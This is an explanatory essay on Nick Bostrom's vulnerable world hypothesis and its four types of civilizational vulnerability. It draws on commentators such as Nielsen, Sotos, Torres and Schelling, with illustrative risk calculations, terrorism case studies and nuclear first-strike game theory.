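# Bostrom's four types of civilizational vulnerability and the responses that suit each

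## What does Bostrom's typology classify?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gains far more control over what individuals and states can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, November 2019) defines the claim precisely and sorts the ways it could come true into four types. They differ in who does the damage and why: a few malicious people, a few powerful actors with bad incentives, a great many weak actors with bad incentives, or well-meaning people with bad luck. The distinction matters because a measure that protects against one type may do nothing against another.

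### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. Overall, people have benefited greatly. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents ...". Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People are still drawing balls, and they cannot put any back.

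Because a black ball must destroy the civilization "that invents it", European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force don't count, though they were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Bostrom knows of no civilization that destroyed itself with its own inventions. The nearest cases are local ones, such as the people of Easter Island, who on the geographer Jared Diamond's account cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom uses "technology" in the widest possible sense, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines, so a black ball could in principle be a way of organizing people.

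Bostrom amends the urn metaphor to address some of its limits. In the simple version, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, but real researchers often have some idea of what they are about to find, so he suggests that a ball's texture could partly indicate its colour. He also adds elastic bands between balls, because one invention leads to others, and replaces the single hand drawing the balls with many.

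A different complaint came from a commenter under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post that announced an early version of the paper. The commenter worried that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing must eventually get the black ball if there is one. Readers would then want to restrict science more broadly than the facts warrant, though the commenter granted that Bostrom does not claim this. In the commenter's version, each ball that comes out changes the colour of those still inside. For example, a century of medical advances has lowered the risk of a human-made pandemic. This seems right, and it means that whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on what else a civilization already has when the technology arrives.

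### The hypothesis and the semi-anarchic default condition

Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly how the world is organized now. The hypothesis does not give a date or imply that devastation is certain. A vulnerable world could still avoid it if technological development stopped or the world became organized differently enough.

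The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for how the world is organized now, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent virtually all illegal acts by individuals or small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have diverse motives. Many care a great deal about money, power, status and convenience, and a small number, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

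In international relations, "anarchy" means the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the term more broadly, to include states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder do not prevent all of it. Societies survive this because one murderer can do only so much harm. If individuals had far greater destructive power, the same gaps in prevention could be fatal to a society.

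Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the first two features describe a civilization mostly by what it lacks, and that words like "governance" might have no clear meaning for beings very unlike humans. This is a fair objection to applying the hypothesis to intelligent species in general, but it matters little for classifying the risks humans face.

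### How bad devastation has to be

Bostrom stipulates that civilizational devastation is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, the first figure works out as

0.15 × 8.2 billion = 1.23 billion,

or about 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of the population this is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The economic threshold is just as far outside experience. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years.

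An event that only just met the 15 per cent threshold would leave about seven billion people alive. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know whether the results of staying in the default condition are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, and a lesser catastrophe could be bad enough. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept a large increase in it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The same reasoning would apply if the threshold were 12 or 20 per cent.

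The four types classify vulnerabilities to devastation, not existential risks. An existential catastrophe is much worse than devastation, since it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The loss of several hundred cities could well count as devastation and yet leave survivors able to rebuild. Bostrom names a separate existential version of the hypothesis, the x-VWH, on which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe. This is a stronger claim, so a reader can accept the ordinary version and reject the x-VWH.

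The typology also excludes natural hazards. A barrage of meteors heading for Earth would be a kind of vulnerability, but no invention would have caused it. Bostrom thinks technological vulnerabilities are plausibly the greater danger, though he finds this less clear for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

### Opening, closing and stabilization

A vulnerability begins at some point and may later end. If somebody discovered an easy way to set off nuclear explosions with household materials, for example, the vulnerability would begin with the discovery. It would end if protective technology became good and cheap enough to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization regressed so far that nobody could cause them any longer. Even such a regression might not end it, since finished bombs could outlast the industry that made them. If no protection is possible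 (Bostrom suspects that this may be so for nuclear weapons) and civilization does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

In a stabilized world, the dangerous capability remains, but people have changed the semi-anarchic default condition enough to keep it from leading to catastrophe. In the example, a police force that caught every bomb-maker in time would stabilize the vulnerability, while a cheap and reliable shield against nuclear blasts would close it. The change needed depends on the vulnerability. Bostrom considers four broad approaches: restricting technology, altering people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

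### Is the hypothesis true?

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He mainly claims that the paper's concepts help people see possibilities they would otherwise miss. Nielsen approves of this approach, arguing that a question can have value before anyone knows the answer.

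Bostrom also gives some reasons for not dismissing the idea as far-fetched. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But the idea that bringing two inert lumps of material together fast enough could destroy a city seems absurd to anyone who does not know the physics, and a few decades earlier nobody had known it.

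Nielsen then describes a planet where the hypothesis would be true but nobody would suspect it, and where only the inhabitants' ignorance of chemistry protects them. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and the sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin coat of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants may never have seen one. Yet a little oxygen and an intense spark would set the grains alight. The burning magnesium would split the carbon dioxide and free more oxygen, and the fire would spread as far as the sand extends.

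Nielsen argues that there could be a simple way to ruin the Earth even though none has occurred by chance. In billions of years, random processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can be arranged, whereas someone who understands the theory can go straight to the dangerous ones. This argument does not show that any such arrangement is possible on Earth, and neither does the example of the magnesium planet.

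Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough converse to Bostrom's hypothesis: humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He wants a continuum of positions between the two, but a person could also hold both at once. Nielsen's hypothesis is about the end of civilization, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, so a technology that reliably killed two billion people without ending civilization would satisfy both.

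### Where the idea came from

Bostrom circulated the paper before the journal published it. Bostrom's *弱势世界假设* (2018), available on his website, is a Chinese translation of version 3.15 of the working paper. The forum post that announced the working paper quotes definitions of the four types in the same words as the 2019 article, so the typology was already in place by then.

The underlying worry is much older. Nielsen says that many authors had discussed it, though he knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's. The entry on the hypothesis at LessWrong, an online forum, makes a similar judgement and traces an early expression of the idea to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He spoke in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima (Hansard, 1945). Russell said that atomic bombs were certain to become much more destructive and much cheaper, and that a far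 more violent explosion, from the fusion of hydrogen, would probably follow. He said all this was bound to happen if scientific civilization went on, and asked whether it is "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether such a society must destroy itself.

Russell's argument has nearly the same structure as Bostrom's. He argued that destructive power would grow as science continued, and that civilization would end unless the political order changed. The change he wanted was to abolish war through an international body that alone held atomic weapons and was strong enough to fight a great power. He did not trust prohibitions that existed only on paper, because a country seriously considering war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it.

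Others in the Lords came close to raising the more general problem. Six weeks earlier, the Earl of Darnley had warned in a notice that keeping the secrets of the bomb "and its successors" would be impracticable (Hansard, 1945). Viscount Maugham, who spoke directly after Russell, thought it impossible to guard against all future inventions and proposed to deal only with the one the House knew about.

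The danger Russell described in his speech was war between states. Bostrom's typology also covers private individuals with their own bombs, ordinary consumers whose small harms add up, and scientists who make an honest mistake, none of whom Russell mentioned.

### The four types

- Type-1, or "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it.
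- Type-2a, or "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first comes off far better.
- Type-2b, or "worse global warming": a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage amounts to devastation.
- Type-0, or "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm devastate civilization by accident. The nickname comes from an imagined physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, until nothing is left of the planet.

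The numbers do not rank the types by severity or likelihood. Bostrom explains in a note that type-0 is the limiting case of type-1, in which a disaster requires zero ill-intentioned actors. The two type-2 forms share a number because both arise from incentives that would tempt most people or governments in the same position, so nobody needs unusual motives. The letters distinguish cases with a few powerful actors (2a) from cases with a great many weak ones (2b).

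Another difference is that the definitions of type-1, type-2a and type-2b refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, but the definition of type-0 does not. This is slightly at odds with the hypothesis itself, according to which civilization averts devastation by leaving that condition. Better policing and firmer agreements between states restrain people who would otherwise do something harmful, but in a type-0 case everyone involved believes the technology is worth using.

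## When could a few malicious people devastate a civilization?

Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability covers technologies "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably use them to devastate civilization. Nearly everyone able to use such a technology would choose not to, but if enough people can use it, a few of them will want to.

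### The "easy nukes" story

The thought experiment starts from a real event on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

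Szilard would have realized that he had to keep the idea secret. But other physicists were bound to think of it too, so he would have had to persuade them to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he gave a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work out the method.

Suppose Szilard then wins over Albert Einstein, and the two convince President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real American government responded by building the bomb, but in this story it bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away. It has to close university physics departments, and the students and professors it forces out speculate about the reason. Some guess correctly and tell their colleagues to impress them. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes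 the secret on principle. Laboratory employees leak information, spies carry it abroad, and scientists in other countries discover the secret independently. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that at least one will do so approaches certainty as their number grows.

The government could also try to remove the materials. No civilization can do without metal, but officials could ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes. Broken glass would still lie around for a long time, and people would hide some of their batteries. Politicians would probably lack the will to try any of this until bombs had destroyed a few cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under close surveillance, and the authorities may execute on the spot anyone caught with forbidden materials. In his pessimistic version, society splits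 into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return once they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

If the weapons designer Ted Taylor was right, people are safe from homemade nuclear weapons mainly because one kind of ingredient is hard to make and governments guard it closely. Taylor, whom Nielsen quotes, thought that someone who already had the plutonium could make a crude bomb quite simply. Nielsen also calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about 50,000 dollars if bought as electricity. One modern American bomb cost about 8,000 dollars per kiloton in 2023 money, including research and testing.

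### Ease and destructiveness

The less damage each attack does, the easier attacks must be for a technology to count as a type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines "very easy nukes", portable thermonuclear weapons that anybody could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which would plainly qualify. A "moderately easy nuke" would take five semi-skilled people a year to build, and would be a bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of type-1 because most cities could well escape destruction, though a well-resourced terrorist organization would become much more dangerous.

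In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team also works for a year, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. This scenario does count as type-1, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last only a few years. The attackers' task is no easier than in the moderate nuclear case, but one team's success is enough, whereas hundreds or thousands of teams would have to succeed with small nuclear bombs.

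Even with very easy nukes, one person could hardly devastate civilization, because he would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The danger is that hundreds of people would each destroy one city. They would not need to coordinate or to want the end of civilization, since someone with a grudge against one city would add as much to the death toll as someone who hates everybody. Bostrom's list of motives includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. More people would presumably be willing to use a weapon that destroys one city than a weapon that kills everyone, so the size of the apocalyptic residual depends partly on the weapon.

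### Two illustrative calculations

Nobody has measured the quantities in the following two calculations, and the figures serve only to show how the reasoning works. In the first, civilization falls to many separate attacks. Suppose that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, are able to make a city-destroying bomb, and that one in a million of them is willing to use it. Then there are

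800,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 800 attacks.

If each attack kills 1.5 million people, the total is

800 × 1.5 million = 1.2 billion deaths,

which is about the threshold for civilizational devastation. The assumption about willingness is close to a guess of Bostrom's, who finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one person in ten million were willing, the bombs would kill 120 million people, a tenth of the threshold. If the bombs were small and killed 50,000 people each, 800 of them would kill 40 million. The calculation also assumes that every attacker succeeds and that the cities stay full, although people would surely start to leave after the first explosions. But it leaves out effects that would make devastation more likely. Bostrom expects the first attack to give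 more people the idea, and economic collapse might meet the threshold for devastation before the deaths did.

In the second calculation, one success is sufficient. Suppose that 10,000 groups are capable of it, and that each has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of doing it. The chance that none of them does it in a given year is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of devastation is about 63 per cent per year. Over five years it is more than 99 per cent. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent per year, each group's chance would have to fall to about one in a million.

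Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a general version of this second calculation. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to estimate how long civilizations survive once many of their members could end them, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of any others. His model has two quantities. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that have the means to end civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. The chance that civilization survives for y years is

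(1 − P)^(E × y).

Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years. In the example above, E × P is 1, so the median is a little over eight months. If a million entities each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, the median would be about 700 years, though the risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years.

The model assumes that the entities act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use always succeeds and always ends civilization. P also includes accidents and incompetence, whereas type-1 is about deliberate acts. Accidents alone can make the risk high. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is over 99 per cent.

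Sotos claims that if P varied around the same average, survival times would only get shorter. This is true if some entities are more dangerous than others, but it can be false if nobody knows how dangerous they all are. Suppose there is an even chance that the 10,000 groups each act at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, and an even chance that they never act at all. The average rate is 1 in 20,000, and at that rate the formula gives civilization less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten years. But the true chance is about 50 per cent, since in half the cases nothing ever happens. So someone who is very unsure about human motives should also be very unsure about how long civilization would last.

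Sotos was generalizing a 2013 model by a researcher named Cooper, in which the time to disaster depends heavily on how disaster is defined. Cooper assumed ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. The mean time to extinction, which Cooper defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, was 8,000 years. But at that rate, ten billion people would make about 1,000 releases in the first year, or nearly three a day, so civilizational devastation in Bostrom's sense would come in the first few days. For the rest of the 8,000 years, the surviving population would presumably be too small to contain many attackers.

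### Who would do it?

Most terrorists do not want to kill everyone because, as Torres points out, their aims usually require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland and the Islamic State wanted Muslim control of the Middle East, and annihilating humanity would have achieved neither goal. Torres is more worried about apocalyptic believers who think the world must end in order to be saved, radical environmentalists who see human extinction as the only way to save the biosphere, and people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres also includes negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering, because some versions of their view seem to imply that it would be best if nobody existed.

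Devastating a civilization takes much less than causing extinction, though. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates four possible aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, one of Torres's examples, carried out a long bombing campaign against modern technology. He wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out. Someone with any of the four aims might cause devastation in Bostrom's sense, so counting only people who want extinction would underestimate the residual.

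The best-known real case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the cult had also looked for a device to cause earthquakes. Aum also tried to make biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes this programme, which failed, as the most extensive of any non-state group.

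For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row, to study what went wrong. At the launch of the study's first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the contrast between the cult's chemical and biological programmes. He said that someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

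According to Bostrom, both Aum and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. This is good evidence that the apocalyptic residual exists and sometimes includes organizations with money and recruits, but poor evidence for any particular estimate of its size, such as one in a million. Bostrom also mentions hackers who shut down a city's services for ransom, for a cause or out of curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than would attack a computer network.

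Past forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attacks, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No attack on the scale they feared followed. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, find that several violent groups have shown an interest in harming humanity as a whole, but that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability". Feltes (2021) reports that analysts generally consider the most destructive attacks improbable because terrorists would find the weapons hard to acquire.

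This is reassuring about the present, but a type-1 technology would remove the obstacle these analysts rely on. Only a few groups now have much influence over global catastrophes. *Who shapes global risk* gives the example of ordinary neighbours, who cannot affect whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. A type-1 technology would give some of those neighbours that sort of power, and nobody knows how they would use it, because people in their position have never had it.

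In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He compares it to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who join. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The claim about totalitarianism is still a conjecture, because a fictional character is not evidence about real attackers and Ćirković's scholarly sources concern totalitarian ideology in general. He is surely right, however, that the residual can grow or shrink, so P in Sotos's model is not a constant of human nature.

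Ćirković also suspects that even a type-1 attack would need some minimum number of people working together. If so, lone misanthropes would have to find each other, trust each other and avoid informers, so a population with thousands of them might contain very few groups capable of an attack.

### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that smaller and smaller groups can do more and more damage. In a November 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he observes that many people in the technology world believe this, whether the means are guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these. Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than a person could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

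Anders Sandberg, who commented on Bostrom's paper, looked for a trend and did not find a strong one. His historical index of weapons' theoretical lethality rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but when he divided it by cost, nuclear weapons came out about level with the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. A commenter on Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed that the Soviet collapse left many warheads unguarded. This is a fair point about cost, but stolen warheads would arm a few groups at most and could not give millions of people the ability to destroy a city.

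Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim the world is already vulnerable, and a future black ball need not continue any trend. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944. Nielsen's argument about directed search, though not a reply to Hanson, supports this: dangerous weapons usually come from a new understanding of nature, which can arrive suddenly. The lack of a trend therefore does not refute the hypothesis, but it does mean that anyone who expects a type-1 technology soon should be able to name a field that might produce one and explain why.

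### Synthetic biology as the test case

Bostrom thinks synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts, could produce a discovery that "suddenly democratizes mass destruction". Sotos explains why biology might break with the historical pattern. A bomb does its damage once, and a bigger explosion generally takes more material and a bigger organization. By contrast, an organism that copies itself can spread around the world at low cost and without heavy industry. Measures of lethality per dollar are therefore of little use here, because the attacker pays for only the first copy. Sotos also cites a 2016 warning from the US President's science advisers that technically competent individuals with access to modern laboratories, as well as states, might use engineered microorganisms destructively.

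To estimate how many people might be able to use a civilization-ending genetic technique, if one appeared, Sotos counted the people who had written scientific articles on genetic techniques. From 2008 to 2015 there were more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five articles. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. He puts E, the number of people able to end civilization with any technology, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. But he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise it to 10,000.

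Sotos's most worrying scenario involves medicine. Suppose hospitals someday employ a million people who routinely write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses to treat diseases such as cancer. If some advance made all of them capable of ending civilization, keeping the total risk under 1 per cent for ten years would require each person to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so. Sotos suspects that this is impossible, given human nature. The scenario rests on many assumptions, including a highly contagious therapeutic virus and patients who refuse vaccination because it would rule out later treatment.

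As of October 2026, no small group has caused anything close to civilizational devastation with an engineered organism, so synthetic biology is a possible type-1 vulnerability, not an established one. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the work has become "moderately easy", in Bostrom's terms. Aum's failure is evidence that it was not in the early 1990s, even for an organized and determined group. Since then, as Bostrom notes, better tools have let amateurs do things that once required a professional laboratory. But if Danzig is right about what stopped Aum, published information alone would not have been enough, and the most worrying tools are those that replace practical skill.

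Defences matter as much as weapons, and Nielsen points out that they include what people's immune systems can already resist. In Sotos's model, better defences reduce E, the number of groups capable of ending civilization. But people would first have to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the agent took hold. An attacker could also switch to an agent that needs a different remedy. Suppose a complete defence takes two years to reach everyone. If there are 10,000 capable groups, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending civilization, civilization would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving the wait. If each group's chance were 1 in 10 million, a figure Sotos also uses, it would have a 99.8 per cent chance.

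## How can ordinary incentives lead to devastation?

Type-1 vulnerabilities depend on people with unusual motives, but type-2a and type-2b vulnerabilities do not. Bostrom points out that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do so. With nine nuclear-armed states, the expected number of willing attackers at that rate is nine millionths. The same rate gave 800 attacks in the illustrative calculation for easy nukes, because 800 million people could make a bomb. But even a few states become dangerous when their situation gives a normal government a strong reason to attack, such as fear that an enemy will attack first.

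### One powerful actor or a great many weak ones

Type-2a and type-2b vulnerabilities both arise, at some level of technology, from the incentives actors face in the semi-anarchic default condition. In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation.

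In a type-2a vulnerability, a single actor can devastate civilization with one decision, for example by ordering a nuclear first strike. A type-2b vulnerability doesn't require anyone to have that ability, because the devastation comes from the combined actions of many actors, each contributing too little to matter on its own.

A type-2a incentive can arise from circumstances that only two or three governments face, while a type-2b incentive has to influence a large part of the world's population. The type-2b incentive will therefore usually be something like money, status or convenience. Bostrom says that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive a car or chop down a few trees did so.

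### How a secure second strike discourages attack

By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, more than enough to devastate civilization. Nuclear strategists widely believe that secure second-strike capability on both sides limited the incentive to strike first, because enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Both superpowers roughly had this capability by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans emphasized striking the Soviet nuclear arsenal first in a crisis much more.

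Submarines carrying nuclear missiles helped most, because strategists thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. The alternatives had drawbacks. For a time the United States kept some of its long-range bombers in the air at all times, which was very costly and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened missile silos could protect one side's weapons, but a side with enough of them might also be able to destroy the other side's weapons. Missile launchers that could move by road were harder to hit, but the Soviet Union did not deploy them until 1985, a few years before the Cold War ended.

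Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario changes three technical facts so that no government could count on being able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Some technology makes submarines easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so a government can't launch its own missiles as soon as the enemy's are on their way. Whoever struck first would survive fairly well, or might at least think so, and the less aggressive side would be utterly destroyed.

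The assumption about submarines may be close to what happened. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that for a period the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where each one was, in port or at sea. The commander felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. The United States never used this advantage. Soviet missiles on land would still have been a danger, but the episode suggests that the opportunity to destroy an enemy's weapons does not lead to war by itself.

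Scholars disagree about whether mutual deterrence made the Cold War safe. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

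### When does striking first pay?

An invented example shows why the survival of weapons matters so much. Each number below is one side's outcome, where 0 is peace and −100 is the worst possible result.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **This side strikes** | −10 | −60 |

Let q be the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting then has an expected value of −100q. Striking has an expected value of

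−10 × (1 − q) − 60q = −10 − 50q.

Striking is better when −10 − 50q is greater than −100q, that is, when q is above 0.2. So a government that thinks its enemy is more than 20 per cent likely to attack does better by attacking first, even though peace is the best outcome for both sides. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it does better to wait.

If the enemy does not attack, a side that attacks does 10 points worse than if it had waited (−10 rather than 0). If the enemy does attack, a side that also attacks does 40 points better (−60 rather than −100), so the threshold is 10/(10 + 40), or 20 per cent. New technology can therefore make a crisis more dangerous by reducing the attacker's loss from an unanswered first strike, or by making it worse to be the side that waited.

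Now suppose that both sides have a secure second strike. A side that strikes an enemy who would have waited suffers retaliation and ends at −90, and if both strike, both end at −100. Being struck first is still −100. The expected value of striking becomes

−90 × (1 − q) − 100q = −90 − 10q,

which is greater than −100q only if q is more than 1. No probability is more than 1, so striking first never pays. Even a government that was certain of an attack would gain nothing by getting in first. The weapons in the two cases could be equally destructive, and the only difference is whether enough of them survive.

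These calculations depend on leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong. Bostrom notes that a first strike would also harm the attacker, because radioactive fallout would reach its allies and to some degree its own territory, and the world economy would fall into a depression. During the Cold War, military planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. If a first strike would cause one, the attacker's loss might be much closer to 90 than to 10 even if nobody retaliated, but this could only restrain leaders who knew about it.

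### How mutual fear can grow

In the example without a secure second strike, peace lasts as long as each government thinks the chance of attack is low enough. That estimate might rise even if neither side's aims change. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) analysed the idea that a small initial chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side's fear increases the other's. He wanted to know whether this could happen even to two rational players who understood their predicament.

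In his best-known illustration, which Sethi (2012) quotes in a blog post on self-defence law, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder believes the burglar wants to shoot, and so on.

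The numbers in the payoff example show how this might happen between states. Suppose each government believes there is a 15 per cent chance that the other has a leader who will attack regardless. This is below the 20 per cent threshold, so an ordinary government waits. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the other country has a more hawkish leader, who loses only 5 points from an unnecessary attack instead of 10. The threshold for this leader is 5/(5 + 40), or about 11 per cent. Since he faces at least a 15 per cent chance of attack, he will strike. The total chance of attack is now 25 per cent, so the ordinary government will strike too. Once both governments have worked this out, war is certain, even though the chance that either one had a leader set on attacking was only 15 per cent.

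Real leaders do not reason so mechanically, and they can talk to each other, wait for more information or back down. But the example shows why a type-2a vulnerability can exist among governments that all prefer peace. It can exist even when they understand their situation, and understanding it better may make them more afraid.

Fear of surprise attack also changes which arms limits are a good idea. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling argued that focusing on this problem can completely reverse the usual thinking about disarmament, using a limit on missile numbers as his example. Suppose that a country can deter an attack only if about 100 of its missiles would survive, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy can reduce them to about 100 by firing 200. If the country has 400, the enemy has to halve the force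 twice. This takes 800 missiles, because the enemy cannot tell which targets are left and has to fire at all of them again. If the country has 800, the enemy has to halve the force three times, which takes 2,400.

On these assumptions, two countries with 800 missiles each are much safer from surprise attack than two countries with 200 each, though a war between them would be worse. This holds only if the numbers are roughly equal, because a country with 800 missiles could easily disarm a country with 200. Bostrom sees this as the problem with large numbers of silos.

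Since neither side wants the war, even enemies have something to cooperate on. In a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, Schelling (2005) called for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely or to limit its scope and violence. He thought the traditional focus on disarmament had left this vast area unexplored.

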